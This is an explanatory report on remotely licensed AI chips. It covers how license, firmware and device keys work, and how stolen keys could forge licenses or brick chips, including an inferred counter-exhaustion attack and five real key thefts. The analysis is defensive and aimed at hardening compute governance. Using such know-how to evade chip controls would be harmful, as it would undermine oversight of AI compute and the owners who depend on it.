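# Stolen Signing Keys and Malicious Lockout in Remotely Licensed AI Chips

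## How a remotely licensed chip works and which keys it trusts

AI accelerators are specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. A remotely licensed accelerator would work only while it held a current license, a short digital message that lets one particular chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time. An outside body, called the issuer, would decide on licenses and sign them. The issuer might be the chip's manufacturer, a regulator, or a group of states. If a license ran out and no new one arrived, the chip would stop or, in some designs, slow sharply.

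The idea of licensing chips remotely grew out of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting around the restrictions. If chips need regular renewal, a smuggled one soon becomes useless. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license" for data-center AI chips. A hardened security module on each chip would tie its operation to a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as a product key unlocks commercial software. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give Intel On Demand as an example of a similar system already on sale. Its customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. They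 also warn against confusing the license that a chip reads with the unrelated export license that a government grants to a seller.

Such a scheme can fail in two opposite ways. A thief who gets the issuer's secret key can make licenses that chips accept, so licensing no longer restricts chip use. If someone instead destroys the key, or seizes it and refuses to sign licenses, chips stop working for their rightful owners. How bad either failure would be depends on which keys a chip accepts and what each key can authorize.

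### Signatures, secure boot and rollback protection

A remotely licensed chip has to distinguish real licenses from fakes while in the hands of the person with the most reason to fake one. Public-key cryptography lets it do this without storing a password or other shared secret, which an owner with the right equipment might read out of the chip. The issuer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. To sign a message, the issuer's computer reduces the message to a short fingerprint (a hash) and combines that with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then run a test that passes only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so changing even one digit of the message makes the test fail.

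The public key therefore doesn't need to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement, because an owner who could put his own public key into the chip could sign his own licenses. A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not who used it or whether they were authorized to.

The same mathematics already protects firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's basic functions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections. With secure boot, a device runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, whereas its owner can rewrite ordinary software at will. But an old firmware version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so rollback protection makes the device reject any version below a set minimum. The device stores that minimum in secure memory, where it can only be raised.

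Neither protection is absolute. If a chip has no defenses against voltage tampering, an attacker with physical access can disturb its supply voltage during the signature check and make an invalid signature pass. This attack is delicate and has to be carried out on one chip at a time, whereas a stolen private key would work on all of them.

### Petrie's firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, designed the simplest version he could, which a manufacturer might deliver as an update to chips already sold. His license is a small signed file with three entries: the chip's ID, the license's own ID, and a number of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal timer, so counting cycles roughly measures running time. The example license allows 10^15 cycles, or a little under six days on a chip that ticks two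 billion times a second.

After secure boot the chip looks in its memory for a license and applies four checks:

1. The chip ID in the license must match the chip's own ID, or an owner could use one license on thousands of chips.
2. The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before, which rules out reuse.
3. The allowance must make sense; a negative number, for instance, fails.
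4. The signature must pass the test against the regulator's public key.

If a license passes, the chip records the license's ID as used and adds the licensed cycles to a usage meter, which counts down as the chip works. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and stays halted.

Much of the difficulty is recording which licenses the chip has used. An owner who can rewrite that record can reuse the same license indefinitely, so the chip needs a counter that can't be reversed. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny on-chip fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of these left, which would limit how many licenses it could accept in its lifetime and push the issuer towards fewer, larger licenses. For chips without suitable memory, his fallback is for the chip to generate a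 request containing random data each time it boots and wait for the regulator to sign it.

In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of a partly used license. Owners can reduce the effect by storing several licenses, which also protects an honest data center if the supply of licenses is interrupted. Petrie lists stockpiling among the attacks, however, because an owner with spare licenses could keep computing after the regulator had decided to stop them.

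He proposes that a regulator decide who gets licenses, because a manufacturer has a commercial interest in never refusing a customer. The manufacturer's existing servers could still deliver the license files. An owner of chips with no network connection could apply by email or through a web portal.

The manufacturer's firmware-signing key can be used to override the regulator's license-signing key, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. The manufacturer's signature protects that firmware from tampering, so anyone who can sign firmware can issue a version with a different public key or no license check, and chips will run it. Petrie says that both signing keys need protection, and adds that, besides the risk of theft, a bribed or planted employee could put a back door into firmware that the manufacturer then unknowingly signs.

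### Petrie's embedded off-switch

A year later, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed moving the check from firmware into the circuitry, with thousands of small "security blocks" scattered across each chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary piece of ordinary logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data left or right. If a block disables that logic, the chip's results are wrong. To run the chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most or all of the blocks without damaging the logic packed in beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

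A block requests a license by generating a nonce, a random number meant to be used once. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the issuer, probably through the owner. For each nonce, the issuer signs and returns a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its stored allowance. Each operation the block permits lowers the allowance by one, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off the logic it controls.

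Each license answers a fresh nonce, so replaying a recorded license does not work. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any previously licensed one at about 10^-25. His inputs (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years) give 3.65 trillion licenses, not the 36 trillion he states, so the chance is nearer 10^-26, which is also negligible. The exchange requires the chip to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of data, and Petrie concedes that operators of data centers with no outside connection may worry about what else could leave by that route.

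The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers on, so an owner can't gain allowance by resetting the block. But any unused allowance is also lost in a restart, so after a power cut, a data center full of these chips would have to reach the issuer before it could compute again. The firmware design is less vulnerable to this problem because it stores licenses.

Both designs are dead man's switches, meaning that the chip stops when permission fails to arrive and nobody ever sends an "off" command. They work this way because such a command might never reach the chip. A stolen chip may sit at an unknown address in a shielded room with no internet connection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls expiring permission the only reliable form of remote off-switch, since the owner can block any message that would tell the chip to stop.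 Blocking a license gains the owner nothing, because the chip stops without one. The drawback is that the chip stops whenever a license fails to arrive, whether because a regulator deliberately refused it, a cable was cut or the signing center caught fire.

In this design, the factory builds the public key into the chip's physical circuit pattern. Petrie prefers this to writing the key in afterwards because it leaves less room for error or sabotage during configuration. It also prevents anyone with the firmware-signing key from using it to change the license check. But nobody can replace the public key after the chip leaves the factory, which is a problem if a thief obtains the matching private key.

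He also sketches alternative blocks that would sit alongside the main type in case public-key methods fail, for example if quantum computers become able to break the algorithms now in common use. Some of these blocks would share a secret with the issuer. The issuer would then have to keep a copy of each block's secret and guard that database as closely as the signing key.

### Rules that change by agreement

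A third design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), would do more than switch a chip on or off. It would add a second, smaller processor to each AI chip or group of chips. This guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, reads the data and instructions that pass through, and can enforce rules about them, such as a limit on the total computation used to train one model. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure wipes the secrets inside and can also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

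The rules are stored in firmware, and the designers would allow changes only if parties named in advance agree. Petrie and Aarne describe a quorum check, or k-of-n rule. The processor counts valid signatures from different authorized signers and installs an update only if at least k of the n have signed. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required. Since an owner could decline to install a stricter rule, they add an expiring license that names a minimum firmware version, and chips below that version stop working.

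*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the two hardware approaches. The scattered blocks are stronger because there are many of them, but each is exposed on the chip's surface, with no enclosure. A single guarantee processor is easier to protect physically but is also a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through one would reduce its performance.

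### Three keys and what they can do

A chip can also carry its own private key, the device key, which it uses to sign reports about itself, called attestations. The manufacturer keeps a record of each chip's matching public key. In the firmware design, attestations would let a regulator confirm that a chip has raised its minimum firmware version and that its owner has used up old licenses before asking for more.

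| Key | Who holds the private half | What its holder can make a chip do |
|---|---|---|
| License-signing key | The issuer; a quorum of parties in some designs | Keep running, by signing licenses. The holder stops a chip by not signing, and cannot change its code. |
| Firmware-signing key | The manufacturer; in flexHEG, a quorum for changes to the rules | Run any code the holder chooses. In the firmware design this includes code that skips the license check and code that rejects every license. |
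| Device key | The chip itself, in memory that nobody should be able to read | Nothing directly. Someone who extracts it can impersonate the chip and send false reports in its name. |

The firmware-signing key gives its holder the widest control, and the embedded blocks only partly limit it. The holder could not forge a license that would pass a block's hardware check. But they could probably still keep valid licenses from reaching the block, because Petrie suggests that an ordinary microcontroller on the chip might carry nonces out and licenses in, and a microcontroller runs firmware. If so, checking licenses in hardware protects against forgery much better than it protects against lockout.

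The device key can matter indirectly, even though it looks harmless in the table. If an issuer renews licenses based on attestation reports, someone who uses the device key to forge those reports can obtain genuine licenses without the issuer's key.

### How far along the designs are

None of this is ready to deploy. In April 2026, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. He rated on-chip metering and embedded off-switches "requires R&D", which means they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Cryptographic licensing gets the same rating if it must withstand a determined attacker with physical access to the chip, while a weaker version that builds on security features already in commercial chips is rated near-term. He rated control by several parties who must all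 sign before a training run starts as speculative. He based the ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, likewise describe enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, but they take that judgment from surveys like Ansari's, so it adds little independent support. They present circuits that slow an AI chip by restricting its memory system. In a simulator, some settings cut performance by up to 80 percent. Ma and Forzani explain how to slow a chip once a valid order arrives but leave open who should hold the key.

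In 2024 Petrie thought that a firmware proof of concept for offline licensing, the usual name for these schemes in the research literature, might take three months and a sturdier version six. Public documents suggested to him that the H100 already had the necessary security features, although he could not tell how much secure memory was free. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware and that nobody can add it to chips that lack certain firmware. The two accounts are compatible because Petrie was estimating engineering effort, and only the manufacturer can sign the update.

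Hardware takes longer to change. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the chips adequately. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to build changes into all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips drop out of frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. A licensing scheme adopted tomorrow would therefore cover only part of the world's chips for years.

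### Location checks are a different thing

Public debate often confuses licensing with location verification, which is closer to being deployed. In a typical location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with its device key. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near, and several servers can narrow down where it is. The check involves no license, and a chip that fails it keeps computing. Ansari rates the software version of location verification as near-term. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats location verification as a way for regulators to find out where chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the US Chip Security Act, still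 a bill in November 2026, is also about tracking, whether by inspections, company attestations or location pings.

A location check works like a license once a chip must pass it in order to run. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes this for the next generation of AI chips, which would have to attest securely to their location in order to function. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the pings identify the chip they come from, whoever runs the servers can shut that chip down by not answering it. The operator then has the power of a license issuer. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues suggest making the pings anonymous or having chips accept servers that belong to several different states.

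## Stolen signing keys and forged licenses

A forged license is one that chips accept although the issuer never authorized it. It passes the chip's usual signature check because someone has used the issuer's private key or found a way to get the same result without it, so a better signature test would not expose it. The term excludes cruder tricks, such as editing or replaying a genuine license or tampering with one chip's supply voltage.

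An attacker can forge licenses by copying the license-signing key, or by breaking into the issuer's systems and using them to sign licenses without taking the key. If the signature algorithm has a weakness, the attacker may need only the issuer's public key.

### What a stolen license-signing key is good for

A saboteur would gain little by copying the license-signing key for chips with a pure dead man's switch, because the key can only grant permission and there is no "off" command to sign. The issuer still has the original key, so it keeps sending genuine licenses and everyone else's chips keep running. In his paper on embedded off-switches, Petrie therefore lists theft and deletion of the key as separate attacks, and only deletion disables chips.

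A stolen signing key helps those whose chips the scheme is supposed to stop, such as a smuggler or a government that has agreed to a limit. With Petrie's firmware design, they could sign years' worth of licenses in an afternoon and then no longer need the key. The embedded off-switch requires more work because every security block needs a signed response to a fresh nonce. For 10,000 chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, they would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second, which one ordinary server can handle. But they would have to keep the key in constant use somewhere the chips' requests can reach, which leaves investigators more to find than licenses signed long in advance.

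### Why the issuer may never notice

A chip can't tell a forged license from a genuine one, so detection has to happen elsewhere, but the issuer sees only what owners send it. An owner with forged licenses can stop applying for genuine ones. To the issuer, the chip then looks like one that has burned out, or like a smuggled one that has shut down for lack of a license, as intended. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that national regulators or a treaty body ration computing power through such licenses. It lists as an advantage that the method works on chips with no internet connection, but that isolation also hides forgery from the issuer. The paper calls forged licenses a major enforcement risk and responds with a general call for secure key management.

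A more careful cheat would keep applying for genuine licenses, to look normal, and use forged ones for the extra work. In the firmware design, the attestation reports that Petrie wants from owners could expose a careless forger. If the highest license ID a chip has recorded is 57 and the issuer has signed only 50 licenses for it, someone else must have signed a license. But the forger can reuse a genuine ID. When the issuer signs license 51 for 10^15 cycles, the forger can sign another license 51 for twice as many and load that one instead, so the recorded ID still matches the issuer's count. To catch this, the reports would have to include the total number of cycles run. In the embedded off-switch, a restart erases what little trace a forged license leaves. Petrie mentions a tamper-resistant log only as future work.

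Physical inspection would work better. If an inspector finds a chip computing and the issuer has no current license on file for it, either the license is forged or the chip's lock is broken. But the inspector has to know where the chip is and get access to the site.

Secrecy matters most between rival states. Suppose several states agree to cap AI training and enforce the cap with expiring licenses. If one steals the key, its chips can run past the cap while everyone else's stop. This advantage lasts only while the others believe the cap binds everybody, so the thief has good reason to keep the theft secret and forge licenses only for chips on its own territory. The other states may end up worse off than with no agreement, since without one they would have known they were in a race. Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a covert, billion-dollar project without state backing, and his harder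 case is a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. A state that secretly steals a key would have a government's resources and also stay hidden.

### How a forged license could stop a chip

A stolen license-signing key normally can't stop other people's chips, but it could under Petrie's 2024 firmware design. This attack is inferred from Petrie's published rules, and he doesn't describe it. The firmware requires each license ID to be higher than any the chip has used before, but Petrie doesn't limit how much higher it can be.

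Suppose the license ID is a 64-bit number and a chip has reached license 50. A thief signs a license for that chip with the largest possible ID, 2^64 − 1, and a very small allowance. The chip accepts the license, records the ID and uses up the allowance almost at once. The issuer then sends license 51, which the chip rejects as old. No higher ID fits in 64 bits, so the issuer cannot sign anything the chip will accept. If the chip keeps its record in one-way eFuses, the lockout may amount to bricking unless the manufacturer can supply firmware that keeps the record some other way.

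A thief with the signing key would also need a way to get malicious licenses onto the chips. Each license works on only one chip, and no owner would knowingly load a malicious one, so the thief would have to insert it into the delivery path. The most likely place is the manufacturer's servers, if those servers deliver the licenses.

The fix is to limit how far each license can advance the counter. If the chip accepts an ID only when it is at most ten higher than the last one, an attacker would need about 1.8 × 10^18 forged licenses to reach the end of a 64-bit range. A few forged licenses might push the counter from 50 to 90, but the owner could report the new value and the issuer could number new licenses from there. A counter made of a hundred spare fuses is harder to protect, because a hundred forged licenses would use it up even if each could advance it by only one. Requiring each license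 to run for at least 10^15 cycles would make this take about 19 months at two billion cycles a second, unless the attacker could also force restarts, since the chip takes a new license every time it boots.

Petrie's main embedded design has no such counter, so it avoids the problem. He also sketches a block for cases where nobody can verify the random number generator. This block builds its nonces from a counter that permanently sets one fuse-like bit per license, and he allows 2,000 bits for five years of daily use. A forger who could submit 2,000 licenses to the block would probably use up all the bits.

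### The firmware-signing key works in both directions

Theft of the firmware-signing key is worse. In the firmware design, the thief can sign a version with no license check, and that single file permanently unlocks every chip of the same model. The thief can give the file to anyone without sharing the key, whereas each forged license works on one chip for a limited time. The thief could also sign a version that rejects every license, which could cause a mass outage. Rollback protection stops neither attack, because it blocks only versions numbered below the chip's stored minimum, and whoever signs the firmware chooses its number.

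### Forging licenses by breaking the mathematics

A forger who can break the signature algorithm doesn't need to steal the private key. Petrie's main security block uses ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The private key is a secret whole number. A computer calculates the public key by adding a fixed, published point on a curve to itself that many times, using a special rule for addition. This is quick, but working backward from the public key to the private key is very slow. For a common 256-bit curve, the best published general attack using ordinary computers takes around 2^128 steps, which is far out of reach.

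RSA, the other widely used signature method, relies instead on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and fell twice in September 2026. Eric Lu first factored an 862-bit number. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a key of that size is about as hard to break as a 74-bit secret key. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*, which he had found using Anthropic's Claude. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on idle GPUs, and that Weis thinks many organizations with large GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys.

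The standard formula for the running time of this factoring method supports him. By that formula, a 1024-bit number is only about 30 times harder to factor than the 896-bit one, while a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) also gives the 35 billion figure, and it attributes the September records to faster engineering. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures under them. Keys of 2048 bits and above remain secure against these attacks.

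The factoring records don't directly affect the security of ECDSA licenses, because the factoring method doesn't work on elliptic curves. The records would matter for a chip whose manufacturer signs firmware with a short RSA key. They also show how quickly AI agents can use up a safety margin, which is a concern for a key that has to last as long as the chip.

ECDSA has faced a different suspicion, about where its curves came from. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explains that the US standards agency NIST published five of them in 2000, each derived from an arbitrary starting number, or seed, supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA never explained the seeds, and some people suspected that it had searched for ones that gave curves it alone could break. This was not absurd, because the NSA did put a back door into a random number generator called Dual_EC, although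 Schneier (2023) pointed out in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the back door involved different constants. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result.

Knowing where the seeds came from doesn't help anyone forge a license, because the seeds are public inputs used to generate the curves, not private keys. It makes a deliberate back door much less plausible, but it doesn't rule out an accidental weakness. The finding matters most for licensing shared between states, because other governments would be unlikely to accept ECDSA licenses if they thought the US government could forge them.

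A large enough quantum computer would break both ECDSA and RSA by calculating the private key from the public one, but that is some way off. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored on quantum hardware by the algorithm such an attack would use, and cites a 2025 estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take just under a million error-prone quantum bits. NIST plans to deprecate the older methods in 2030 and disallow them in 2035, when chips designed today could still be running.

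The danger may arise before quantum computers are capable enough to pose it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reported that Amazon and Apple were among the companies backing the call.

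The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods, which include ECDSA. If ECDSA is affected, a licensing scheme that relies on it alone could fail without any break-in at the issuer for investigators to find.

Post-quantum signatures would be the obvious choice for a new chip, but they are newer and less tested. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that no production system uses. In November, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has standardized. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the attack does not break the standard. In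 CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers judged that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical, but they expected it to improve.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. To combine schemes, a chip could require two signatures of different types on each license, so that a forger would have to break both. Quick replacement would be harder with Petrie's off-switch because its public key cannot be changed.

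Because each chip in Petrie's design has a mix of block types, breaking ECDSA would unlock only the blocks that use it. As a last resort, he proposes a block that uses no cryptographic algorithm. It stores 10,000 secret bits, which the issuer also knows, and each license must contain the 50 bits that the block's nonce selects. After about a hundred licenses over five years, an owner who had kept every one would know at most half of the secret. To forge the next license, the owner would have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which would take up to about a year at one guess per second. The issuer's database of these secrets would also be a target for theft.

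### Five real thefts

The best accounts of three of the thefts below come from people who investigated them first-hand. For *Black Tulip* (2012), Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues examined the network of the Dutch company DigiNotar after its breach. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) drew on interviews with 20 organizations. Binarly, a security company, analyzed the leaked files for *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023). The public record on the RSA SecurID and Nvidia thefts is thinner.

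| Case | What the attackers got | How | Time to detection | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Use of keys that sign website certificates | From public web servers through to the signing servers | 32 days after the break-in, 9 after the first false certificate | At least 531 false certificates; interception of about 300,000 users' traffic |
| RSA SecurID, 2011 | Secret values behind login codes | Network intrusion | Start of the intrusion not established | Use in an attack on Lockheed Martin; mass replacement of tokens |
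| Nvidia, 2022 | Two expired code-signing certificates and their private keys | Break-in by the extortion group Lapsus$ | Days; the thieves made themselves known | Malware signed as Nvidia software |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A signing key from 2016 | Unknown | About a month after the first known use | Access to email at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts |
| MSI, 2023 | Firmware keys for 57 products and boot keys for 166 | Extortion attack; the keys were in stolen source code | Up to two months, when the keys appeared in a leak | Loss of boot protection on affected devices; no known malicious MSI firmware |

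The Microsoft case is the closest parallel to a secretly forged license. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used the stolen key to sign access tokens, the digital passes that let a user into an email account, and Microsoft's systems accepted them. The US State Department, rather than Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, because the department had paid for extra logging and written its own rule to flag odd access to mailboxes. Microsoft took ten more days to realize that its own key had signed the tokens. If someone used forged licenses on their own chips, there would be no victim who might discover the forgery by checking logs.

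Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses about how the thieves got the key, including that an insider took it when it was created and that a quantum computer broke the cryptography. In September 2023 it named a leaked crash file as the probable source, but later admitted that it had found no such file containing the key. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen. An issuer that discovered a forged license could not tell from the signature how it was forged, so it might not know whether an outsider had stolen the key, an insider had leaked it, or someone had exploited a flaw in the algorithm.

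Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it stopped replacing keys of this type that year because the manual procedure had contributed to a major cloud outage and it feared locking out legitimate users. The old key therefore still worked when the thieves used it. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate software flaw let the thieves use it to open the email of companies and government departments as well.

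The intruder who forged certificates at DigiNotar probably did so without extracting a signing key. The company kept its keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without releasing the key. Staff activated the keys with smartcards and evidently left some keys active so that routine lists could go out automatically. The intruder could therefore use the compromised servers to make the module sign whatever he liked. He could also alter the logs, which were on the same servers, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not establish how many false certificates existed. DigiNotar thought it had contained the breach by the end of July, but a false certificate for Google's sites was still in use in late August, mostly against people in Iran, when someone published it. The affair ended in the company's liquidation, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by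 Dutch Govt*.

Investigators could estimate the number of victims only because browsers had checked with DigiNotar's own server whether the Google certificate was still valid, which left 298,140 internet addresses in its records. Licensed chips make no such check, so they wouldn't leave a similar record. The embedded off-switch would limit forgery better than the firmware design. An intruder with a few days' access to the signing system could stockpile firmware licenses with future IDs, but couldn't sign licenses for nonces that the security blocks hadn't generated yet. The intruder could still load his own chips with allowance while he had access, unless the blocks capped how much they store.

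The SecurID theft is relevant to designs that rely on shared secrets. RSA, a security company that shares its name with the algorithm, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that generate login codes from a secret value called a seed. Anyone who has the seed can generate the same codes, as Sophos explained. RSA disclosed the break-in in mid-March 2011, and its open letter was almost the only information available at the time, according to Mohan's *RSA Breach Notification* (2011). The company first assured customers that the stolen data did not allow a successful direct attack on them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace compromised SecureID tokens*. It had to reverse that assurance 11 weeks later. ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) quotes RSA's confirmation, dated 2 June, that attackers had used the data against the defense contractor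 Lockheed Martin. The Cyber Safety Review Board has since described the stolen material as the secret keys behind the codes. Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Lockheed could mail out the new tokens, but that is hardly practical for AI chips installed in a data center.

Any licensing scheme would strengthen the motive that Nvidia's attackers had. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reports that Lapsus$ threatened to publish stolen data unless the company removed a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 30 graphics cards. Petrie compares his firmware to that limit and thinks a license check would probably be simpler to build. Vumetric's *Nvidia's Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022) dates the attack to 23 February, and researchers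 found malware signed with the stolen certificates within about ten days. Nvidia used these certificates to sign Windows drivers and programs, which is separate from approving a graphics card's firmware.

Both certificates had expired, but Windows still loaded the malware. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* attributes this to a rule that requires extra proof of date only for certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes an attack driver that carried one of the stolen signatures. An expiry date protects a device only if the device enforces it when checking signatures, and Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles rather than tracking dates.

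MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, lost the type of keys that matter most here, which decide what firmware a machine will run. CyberMaterial's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys Impact Devices* (2023) reports that a gang called Money Message attacked the company in March, demanded $4 million and began publishing the files when nobody paid. The files included private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking a computer's firmware before it starts. Intel said MSI had generated these keys itself, according to DecryptedTech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft*. Binarly searched the firmware on MSI's website and found no sign that anyone had planted malicious code in it.

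The affected devices will remain exposed after the incident, however, because Boot Guard machines store a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key permanently in fuses. Anyone with the leaked private key can sign altered firmware that passes the check on those devices. Binarly also found that Boot Guard keys from an earlier leak, in 2022, still worked on many devices in use, and that Intel and Supermicro machines shared one of those keys. An AI chip with its public key built into the circuit would have the same weakness, though using a different key for each batch would limit how many chips one theft exposed.

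## Mass lockout: how working chips could be made to stop

A lockout stops or severely slows chips that their owners are entitled to use. If chips have a dead man's switch, an attacker could cause a lockout without touching them, by blocking new licenses until the old ones expire. The worst outcome is bricking, in which no later license can restart the chip and the owner has to repair or replace it.

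### Five routes to a lockout

| Route | What an attacker needs | When chips stop | How owners recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld licenses | Control of the issuer's decisions or its list of approved chips | As licenses run out | The issuer signs new licenses |
| Disabled server or network | A way to interrupt the issuer's service, possibly from outside | As licenses run out | Engineers restore the service or deliver licenses another way |
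| Destroyed license-signing key | Access to every copy of the key | As licenses run out | New firmware in the firmware design; new chips in the embedded design |
| Malicious signed firmware | The firmware-signing key or a planted employee, and owners who install the update | When the new firmware starts | Corrected firmware, if the chip still accepts it |
| "Off" command | The key or management system behind the command, and a live connection to the chips | Within minutes | An "on" command, if the design has one |

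Withholding licenses doesn't require the signing key. An intruder who could edit the list of approved chips could make the issuer refuse one company's requests while still granting everyone else's. The company would then have to persuade the issuer that the refusal was a mistake. A government with power over the issuer could also make it refuse a company's requests.

Interrupting the service takes the least access, since an attacker might flood the issuer's servers with traffic or cut a cable. Petrie recommends that licenses for his embedded off-switch last for days, to leave time to set up another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. Each chip sends out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, so the requests from 10,000 chips come to about 100 megabytes and fit on a USB stick. But if the chips restarted while the courier was traveling, their security blocks would generate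 new nonces and reject licenses made for the old ones.

Petrie writes that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the license-signing key. That is true of the embedded design, because nobody can change the public key in the circuit. But in his firmware design, the manufacturer could sign new firmware containing a new public key. A halted chip should still be able to load that firmware, because the chip completes secure boot before it looks for a license.

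An attacker who copied the key before destroying the issuer's copies could do more damage than one who only destroyed them. They could keep their own chips running while everyone else's stopped, and could also demand a ransom for the last copy. Even if the issuer paid and got the key back, the attacker could keep a copy and use it to forge licenses.

Malicious firmware can disable a chip before its license expires, so long licenses give no protection against it. But owners have to install it, and a data center that tries each update on a few machines first would lose only those. Rollback protection could make the damage permanent. If the malicious version raised a chip's minimum version number to the highest possible value, the chip would reject every later fix. Designers could prevent this by limiting how far one update can raise the minimum.

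Neither of Petrie's designs includes an "off" command. Such a command would reliably reach only connected chips, which mostly belong to owners who follow the rules.

### How fast a fleet would stop

A chip can't distinguish a deliberate refusal to renew its license from a broken server, so designers can only choose one length of time for it to keep running in both cases.

If a fleet's 30-day licenses expire evenly across the month and each is renewed on its last day, a complete issuer failure stops a thirtieth of the chips each day. That is 10 percent by day 3, half by day 15 and all by day 30. If the licenses share one expiry date, all the chips run until that date and then stop together. Even an hour-long outage could stop the whole fleet if it happened as the licenses expired, though one that ended a day earlier would do no harm.

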